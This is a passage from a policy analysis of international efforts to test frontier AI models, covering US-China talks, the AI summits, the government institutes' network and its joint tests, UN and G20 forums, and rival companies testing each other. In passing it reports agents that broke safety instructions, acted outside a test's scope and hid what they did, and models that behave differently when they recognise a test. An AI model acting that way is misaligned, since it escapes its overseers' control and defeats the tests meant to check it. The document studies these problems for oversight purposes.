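Tests for misuse by third parties, such as criminals and terrorist groups, come next in difficulty. Xi called in September for jointly preventing the misuse of AI, and neither government gains if a gang uses a model to make a pathogen or empty bank accounts. The two governments already cooperate against criminals in other fields. China's foreign ministry reported that their police forces had recently worked together on cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of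 suspects. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi also called their joint work against telecom and cyber fraud productive.

A test for misuse could build on that experience if it avoided each side's secrets. The two governments might choose a set of public questions or software flaws that have already been fixed, run them separately on an open-weight model that both can download, and compare their scores. No company would have to give a foreign tester special access. If the scores differed, the testers would learn something about each other's methods. They would learn little about the strongest closed models. Hacking methods are also harder to share than drug cases, because drug cases reveal no strategic technology. But the governments would have completed a test together, which no official talks have yet achieved.

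A joint test of an unreleased model is unlikely in the same period, as is any promise to delay a release. George Chen of The Asia Group counted the New York talks as a success because both sides agreed to continue, but said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". He expects sensitive subjects such as distillation and AI weapons to wait for later meetings. The chip restrictions that Washington announced in the week of the Shenzhen summit will not have helped to build that trust. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

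Sceptics can also point to the slow pace, since more than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the New York talks. The September agreement created a forum and promised a communication line, but two months later no one had said publicly who would answer it. Supporters can fairly reply that this is normal for a new arrangement between rivals, and that in May the White House had not even mentioned AI. The talks have moved quickly by diplomatic standards but slowly compared with the technology. Developers may release several new generations of models before the two governments finish comparing how they tested one.

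Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December, neither government appears to have publicly announced that model testing will be on the agenda. The two leaders will have to deal with the tariff cuts they left unfinished in Shenzhen and the future of their tariff truce, so AI may get little time. The most useful result for testing would be a date for specialists to meet and discuss containment or incident definitions first.

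## How the AI summits moved away from testing

Three years before Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices with Beijing, a group of governments had already planned to share their test results. They did so at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, at the first of a series of international AI summits. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi gave less attention to testing and more to investment, development and access to the technology. None of the summit texts is legally binding, and the three powers did not all join the same ones:

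| Text | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Joined | Did not join | Joined |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement, May 2024 | Joined | Did not join | Joined |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not join | Joined | Joined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | Joined |

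The two declarations that all three joined contain no specific plan for testing models before release.

### Bletchley's plan for testing

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. They also planned to develop their own testing tools and expertise, but each country remained free to choose its own approach.

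A smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further the next day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where the models would be used. That is more than the exchange of methods that Washington and Beijing are now discussing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers took part in the session. China did not, and the statement's reference to working with governments that have "aligned interests" suggests that the group did not expect to share results with everyone.

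The UK government, which hosted the summit, described the outcome more strongly than the statement did. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". In the statement, however, governments planned to invest in testing only "depending on their circumstances", and they set no date, test or pass mark.

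Participants also left some bolder ideas for later summits. One was to presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and to require it to pass "gates" before deployment. Another was for governments to test models early in training, which might have been useful before the break-ins of 2026. The later summits do not appear to have adopted either idea.

Developers were slow to provide the access they had agreed to. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the new British institute pre-release access. Access later improved through separate agreements between developers and the British and American institutes, but it still depended on the developers' goodwill.

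### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces its three government texts. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two severe dangers to measure: a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight. They wanted proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but governments do not appear to have agreed on a common threshold. China signed none of the three texts, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out joining later.

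The summit's best-known result came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more joined later, among them the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to:

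- assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- decide in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit.

The commitments leave each company to choose its own thresholds, so two companies could both comply even if one released a far more dangerous model than the other. Under the commitments, a company should also take into account evaluations by its "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and share details with it that are too sensitive to publish. Companies do not have to admit foreign testers, so an American developer could honour the commitments by dealing only with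 Washington, and a Chinese one by dealing only with Beijing.

By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. Z.AI has since worked with Concordia AI on a framework for open-weight models. DeepSeek, which never signed, published its own risk policy in December 2026.

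The frameworks that did appear are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many promises were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

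Still, the commitments outlasted the summit that produced them. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, requires its signatories to write one. Regulators can improve an existing framework, even a vague one, more easily than they can start without one.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name Britain had used. Its statement dealt mainly with wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, jobs and energy use. It set out no plan for testing before release. The summit also produced Current AI, a partnership that funds AI projects in the public interest.

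China signed the Paris summit's statement. The United States did not, even though the text contained very little on testing, and neither did Britain, which had started the summit series. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

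India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and organised it around "people, planet and progress". The United States, China and the EU all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relies on voluntary measures for safety. Developers also made voluntary commitments at the summit, including one to improve the evaluation of models in different languages and settings. That testing is useful, but the commitment does not include measuring models' hacking or biological abilities before release.

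### Why the agenda changed

The summits began moving away from testing before Trump returned to office. Participants at Bletchley had already disagreed about which risks deserved priority, and the Seoul Declaration made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety. France had largely prepared the agenda for the Paris summit by the time the new administration took over in January 2025. The change of president better explains why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement than why the statement said what it did.

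Wider membership also contributed to the shift. Most of the governments behind Bletchley's testing plan had their own AI companies or well-funded research agencies, while many countries that joined later had neither. Chatham House argues that developing countries often give priority to obtaining data, computing power and infrastructure, much of which must come from the United States or China. Middle powers also worry about losing access, which makes them less willing to press for strict rules. Chatham House sees a similar retreat in Europe, where fear of an American backlash and the desire for growth have shifted attention from safety to competitiveness.

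Consensus makes the problem worse. A summit has no votes and no way to enforce what it agrees, so a host that wants a large power's signature has to remove whatever that power dislikes. Chatham House says that United Nations negotiations tend to produce "lowest common denominator" texts, and the criticism fits the summit texts well. The smaller group at Bletchley could write a plan for testing because it did not need China's agreement. India got all three powers to sign in New Delhi with a text that required almost nothing of them on testing.

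The hosts and many developing countries have a good case for the wider agenda. Countries that build no frontier models will still live with their effects, as participants at Bletchley pointed out. Some there ranked access to data and computing power among the most important conditions for AI safety. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the next summit, said in July 2026 that Switzerland would press for everyone to take part in AI, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A health ministry about to put a chatbot in rural clinics may reasonably care more about whether it gives safe advice in the local language than about whether an unreleased American model can hack a power grid.

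This is a good reason to add subjects to the agenda, but not to drop release tests. Countries with no testers of their own stand to gain the most from other governments' results. The Bletchley plan was to share results with countries where a model would be used, which would have helped Kenya or Indonesia more than another declaration on access.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second priority could include testing, but the announcement does not mention it. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider has promised to build on all four earlier summits (Schneider, in *From New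 Delhi to Geneva*), so a government that wanted to revive the Bletchley plan could cite that promise. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, Swissinfo reports.

### The network of government institutes

The summits' most practical result is a network of government bodies that test AI or study how to test it. The network grew out of a statement that leaders signed in Seoul, and it began work in November 2024 at a San Francisco meeting hosted by the US Commerce and State Departments. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024) lists the members' four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

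The network soon lost its American leadership. According to a summary by the Korean AI Safety Institute, it had no settled chair from the Paris summit until July 2025. The summary lists this alongside the change of administration in Washington. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, group the change with earlier ones, including the renaming of the American and British institutes.

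The new name describes a narrower purpose. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand AI's dangers and to suggest ways to reduce them. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* instead presents reliable measurement as a way to build public trust and encourage people to adopt AI. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The network also lost less than the new name suggests, because evaluators need sound methods whether they call the work safety or measurement.

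The members have since made progress on those methods. In February 2026 they agreed that evaluators should, among other things, state a test's purpose in advance, report enough detail for others to repeat it, and give the uncertainty of each score (UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities.

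In July the network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full ability and keep results comparable. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute recommends being open about methods but withholding hacking and biological test data and details of successful attacks on safeguards. The network plans further guidance on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

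### Three joint tests

The members have also run three joint tests, which show in practice how far results can depend on the tester.

In the first, in November 2024, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used two government tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to run public benchmarks in school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes this as a proof of concept for methods, so the scores are not an assessment of Llama's safety. The most useful finding was that small differences in method could change a result, and so could the techniques used to optimise the model (TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

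The second test, in February 2025, covered language and hacking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the language part. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Another language model judged the answers, and people then reviewed them.

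The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automatic judge's reliability also varied, so a difference in scores between two languages could come from the model, the translation or the marking. The Korean AI Safety Institute concluded that marking is inherently subjective and translation is never perfect. A regulator in Nairobi therefore cannot assume that a good English result holds in Kiswahili, and cannot find out by machine-translating the English test. On this point, the hosts who wanted a more inclusive agenda and the specialists who wanted better tests were asking for the same thing.

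The third test, in July 2025, moved from chat to agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) concentrates on problems of method rather than on ranking the models. It separately analyses changes in prompt wording and bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the agents worked. An agent may fail a task because of such a bug, and a tester who does not read the logs would then underestimate the model.

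The three tests count as joint testing, the fourth rung of the ladder, only in a limited sense. The first two used models that people could already download, and all three focused mainly on method. The members have never tested an unreleased model together as a network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each institute's role in the exercises, found no published joint test after the third.

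### American support and Chinese participation

According to the same study, the United States took no part in the third test. Its part in the second is less clear, because the study mentions no American absence but the report on the language tests lists nine participants without the United States. The other members continued, with Singapore and Britain providing much of the leadership. The network can therefore continue as a place to compare methods even with weak American support. It can also still draw on American expertise, since the United States was still a member in July 2026 and the new guidance builds on a NIST publication.

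The network could not go much further without the US government. Most frontier models are American, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt even Britain's pre-release access to them. If it extended the same request to the whole network, the other members would have to wait for public releases or work on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. They could still write excellent guidance, but they would often be applying it to a model that millions of people were already using.

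China has never been a member of the network. The network grew out of a text agreed in Seoul that China did not sign, and its founding members were mostly American allies. China's equivalent body began work only in February 2025, after the network's launch. China seems unlikely to become a full member soon. Washington would probably object to discussing hacking tests with a Chinese body while it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and members might share less with one another if Chinese officials took part.

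Partial participation is more realistic. Mandarin was one of the languages in the second and third tests, though no Chinese institute took part. Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI could check the translations and mark a sample of answers without seeing anything secret. They could also repeat the network's public tasks on an open-weight model. Using weights that a Chinese company has already published would avoid Chatham House's objection that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights.

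Containment would be another useful subject. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of a safety test in 2026, so Chinese testers have the same problem as American and British ones. As coordinator, Britain could invite Chinese specialists to a single session on isolating agents without offering them membership, but Britain would still need at least quiet consent from Washington.

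## Which other forums could carry a testing agenda

The network of government institutes has testers but no Chinese member, so a government that wants the United States, China and the European Union to discuss testing together needs another forum. There are many candidates, but no intergovernmental forum has everything it would need to be of much use: all three powers as members, technical staff, a way to handle secret material such as the tasks in a hacking test, and some earlier work on testing.

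| Forum | Are all three powers in it? | Technical staff | Secret material | Work on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Open to experts from all three; the US government opposed it | 40 experts, but no test laboratory | No known arrangement | A study of the Hugging Face break-in |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all | None | No | No known commitment |
| G7 and OECD | China is outside | Policy analysts at the OECD | Not for model tests | A public questionnaire for developers |
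| G20 | Yes | None of its own | Not for AI | None known |
| APEC | The EU is outside | None for testing | No | A line on security assurance for open-source models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China is the only one known to have joined | None announced | Unknown | None known |

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel still includes American scientists, along with Chinese and European ones.

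The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven broad areas, from the economy to child safety, and the panel warns in it that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Testing before release is one answer, because it produces evidence before the harm occurs. But the panel doesn't test models itself and can't demand a developer's records, so it depends on what companies and governments choose to disclose.

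Its first thematic brief is more useful for testers. Published on 21 September, it examines the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where its co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that came together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did.

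The panel wants assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. A government that took this advice would test a developer's isolation and monitoring as well as the model. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as reassurance either. Experts from rival countries managed to publish this careful reading of a single incident together.

It is less clear whether governments will use such work. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel has to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. American opposition makes this harder. If the panel softens its findings to win over the US government, it will lose credibility with scientists, but the US can easily ignore findings from a body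 it voted against.

Governments also have a forum at the UN, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Companies, academics and campaigners also took part (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it (Stanciuc, *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*, 2026). The co-chairs summarise the discussion and do not negotiate a binding text, and the Geneva session appears to have produced no commitment on testing. A second session is due in New York in 2027.

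The United States objects to the UN's role as much as to any particular rule. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China, by contrast, wants the UN at the centre. An American official could accept a testing method that the UN panel had recommended, but would find it awkward to give the panel's recommendation as the reason.

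The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto any action it might take on AI risks. Two days after the panel's brief appeared, Bengio told the Council that developers admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

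In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The second request is much easier to meet because national governments could order disclosure under their own laws. The UN panel could then study each breach as it studied OpenAI's.

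### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the EU takes part in its meetings. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its leaders agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models before and during deployment, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The tests should check whether a model can hack computer systems, copy itself or help with biological or chemical weapons. These dangers are similar to those in the EU's later Code of Practice.

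The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries with a large research staff, turned the G7 code into a reporting framework in February 2025. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they find risks, who tests their models and how they handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 20 or so organisations to respond.

This is the only intergovernmental scheme of its kind in which the public can read several developers' answers to the same questions about testing. But nobody checks the answers, and they describe a company's general practice rather than the results for a particular model. A company could truthfully report that it uses outside testers without revealing that they had only three days and the ordinary customer interface to work with. The EU's AI Office gets more detail from signatories of its Code, but the public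 doesn't see most of it.

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but a Chinese company could still answer the questionnaire, which is open to companies from non-member countries. DeepSeek's new risk policy already covers several of the same subjects. But none of the first respondents was a leading Chinese developer, and Beijing might not want its companies reporting to a body in which it has no vote.

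The OECD's work on incidents may be adopted more widely than its work on testing. In 2025 the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 items such as the severity of the harm and who suffered it. American and Chinese officials have yet to say what counts as an incident for their planned channel. They could borrow from this format without China joining anything, although they would have to add technical details such as the addresses of the computers involved.

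### The G20 under American leadership

All three powers belong to the G20, and the United States holds its presidency in 2026. In principle, that gives Washington a good opportunity to propose common rules for testing, but it has used the presidency for nearly the opposite purpose.

Before a two-day G20 technology meeting opened in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) calls this argument procedural because Washington was opposing any body that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. China's embassy did not say whether China would attend.

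The American position rules out a G20 testing agency, but not an exchange of methods among existing agencies. Testing still has little chance at the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had removed much of the substance from the G20's agenda. The summit may help testing most by giving the American and Chinese presidents a chance to meet.

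The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis, deserves more attention. It brings together central banks and financial regulators, including those of the United States, China and the EU. According to Stan, its chair told G20 finance ministers around the start of September that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Its members are used to discussing sensitive information about banks, and they share an interest in stopping an attack on one bank from spreading to others.

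The board does not test AI models, and nothing suggests that it plans to. But its members could agree on a mock bank network and let each country's testers run the same open-weight model against it. This test would cover only hacking in one industry, but it would need no new institution, so it would technically comply with the American position.

### APEC's texts on AI

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members, including the United States and China but not the EU. China hosted it in 2026 and kept AI on the agenda all year, building on an AI initiative that APEC (2025) had framed mainly around growth and innovation.

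APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu in July. In their joint statement (APEC, 2026), they acknowledged that members take "different approaches" to AI policy and encouraged them to voluntarily share best practices on subjects such as security, technical standards and online scams. They did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, but they encouraged members to support open-source models "that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) repeated the phrase the next day.

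The American and Chinese governments have both accepted wording that links support for open models to assurance during development, although neither country's rules clearly require checks before a developer publishes weights. Nobody has defined this assurance. APEC could ask members to describe what a developer should check before publishing weights, a subject on which Z.AI and DeepSeek have already written policies.

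Most participants in Chengdu had other priorities. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants at the AI forum saw the next challenge as putting AI to use, not building more powerful models. SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, an article from a European project that follows standards policy in China, relays a more ambitious call for mutual recognition of standards, joint monitoring of risks, early warning and a common response to emergencies. The published statements contain no proposals that specific.

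Expectations rose again before APEC leaders met in Shenzhen in November. China sought support for a text on safe and trusted AI and its wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, announced an "important consensus" on AI and mentioned safe deployment and responsible use (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). He gave no details of what members had agreed (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, 2026).

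On 19 November, APEC leaders adopted a general declaration, announced in Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), and a separate statement on technology and jobs, reported in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). The summary in *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), from the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻, lists trade, supply chains, energy, food security, forests and corruption among the declaration's subjects. It mentions digital technology mainly as a help to trade and does not list model testing. If Chen's consensus included a promise to test models before release, no member appears to have announced it.

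### China's world AI organisation

Xi Jinping promoted the idea of a global AI body at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish this body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) describes the agreement as a treaty and the organisation as an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

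The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, the mostly poorer countries outside the Western alliances. Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology alone.

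Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have joined the body, and six weeks after the signing Washington was asking the G20 not to create any AI institutions. Washington's objection to global governance applies more strongly to a body that its main rival founded and hosts. European officials might have fewer objections in principle, but the EU already has binding rules and would gain little by joining a body whose rules are not yet written.

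The organisation has announced no testing staff, laboratory or method, but it could still help its members learn to test models, which the Western forums do poorly. Many members will depend on open-weight models, often Chinese ones, and few have their own testers. If Chinese specialists trained evaluators in Indonesia or Kazakhstan and helped them write tests in local languages, those countries could check a model before using it in public services.

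Outsiders would trust the results more if the evaluators were free to publish unfavourable findings about Chinese models. CAISI has the same credibility problem when its political superiors boast of American dominance. An early report criticising a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba would improve the evaluators' reputation more than another declaration of principles.

### Scientists without a mandate

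Researchers can discuss dangers that officials avoid, because nothing they sign binds their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since 2023, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. They also proposed that no system should mislead its designers about whether it could cross one of the other lines, a deception that would undermine testing.

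Later meetings turned to enforcement. In Venice that September, the group proposed requiring developers to make a strong case for a model's safety before deploying it if the model exceeded set thresholds. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for thorough internal checks and independent evaluation before powerful models are released. These proposals are close to the top of the ladder of agreements, and prominent scientists in both countries support them.

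The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, is less political. More than 100 participants from 11 countries agreed on research priorities, including the need for better ways to measure dangerous abilities and for secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it. They also looked for research that rivals could share because it would help everyone without giving anyone an advantage. The Singaporean government supported the work and has its own testing institute, so it is better placed than most hosts to use such research.

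The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has the widest official backing of these projects. Bengio leads it, and some 30 countries (including China), the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first edition in January 2025. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, and that good results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. The report reviews evidence and makes no recommendations, which helps to keep rival governments involved but leaves officials to decide how to respond.

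Ideas similar to these proposals have reached official policy, for example in the EU's Code of Practice and TC260's latest framework. It is harder to show that the scientists' statements caused this, since developers and regulators were reading the same research. The best-documented link is Bengio, who took part in all three projects, helped write the Code's safety chapter and now co-chairs the UN panel. That gives his ideas an unusually direct route into policy. But the agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people wrote them.

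### Track-two dialogues

Track-two dialogues are talks between experts who do not speak for their governments but often know the people who do. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. It has dealt mostly with military uses of AI and agreeing on definitions, rather than with testing commercial models.

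The dialogue may have had some influence on Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its participants had been discussing military AI for five years by then. But officials had their own reasons to make the promise, and neither government has publicly credited the experts.

Companies have joined such talks too. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023 to discuss AI risks. Such a meeting would be harder to arrange now that American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models.

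The most detailed recent suggestions on testing came from a public discussion at Brookings in October 2026, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, proposed technical exchanges on three problems: how to evaluate the risk of losing control, how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a sandbox that can contain it. Neither country would have to accept limits on its models. Kyle Chan of Brookings favoured "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited or already public information about incidents and share more over time.

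James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet. The two governments see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so he preferred to start with standards, principles and guidelines.

About a month later, Bessent predicted an exchange of testing practices close to the one Sheehan had proposed, but the similarity doesn't show that Bessent took the idea from him or anyone else at Brookings. Chan thinks official talks are indispensable because Chinese experts need a "green light from the top" before they can go far. American experts face a milder limit, since they can speak freely but can't reveal what is in the NSA's benchmark.

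### When companies test one another

In mid-2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Rival governments have not done the same. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated too readily with simulated misuse.

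In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have used the other's programming interface to look for weaknesses and dangers in models already on sale, but not in unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

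*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), likewise describes the models covered by the plan as public. The plan would therefore have found problems only after release. Testing then would still have been useful, since developers keep updating their products and a rival has a strong incentive to find flaws.

Nobody has explained publicly why the deal failed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors based on second-hand reports, Ehsan (2026) writes that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests several obstacles to any such deal. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A written warning from a rival would also make it harder for a company to claim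 in court that it was unaware of a danger.

Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, regards that legal risk as an advantage, because a company would hesitate to ignore a warning. But the risk also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against joining a voluntary scheme. Ehsan concludes that such testing needs a rule that applies to everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, praised the idea, but Ehsan warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could mainly keep smaller competitors out.

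Each of these obstacles would be larger between an American and a Chinese company. Thorough testing produces the same kind of data that distillation needs. OpenAI and Anthropic might accept each other's promise not to keep the data, because they could sue each other in the same courts, but the same promise from DeepSeek would reassure neither of them. A third party that develops no competing model could run the tests and pass on only the findings, but both companies and, in practice, both governments would have to trust it.

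### Small groups and universal ones

Members of larger forums tend to agree on less. OpenAI and Anthropic even agreed on who could keep which data. The ten members of the institutes' network have written detailed guidance on how to run a test. APEC's 21 members agreed to encourage voluntary sharing, and the UN's 193 members created a panel that may describe the evidence but not prescribe policy.

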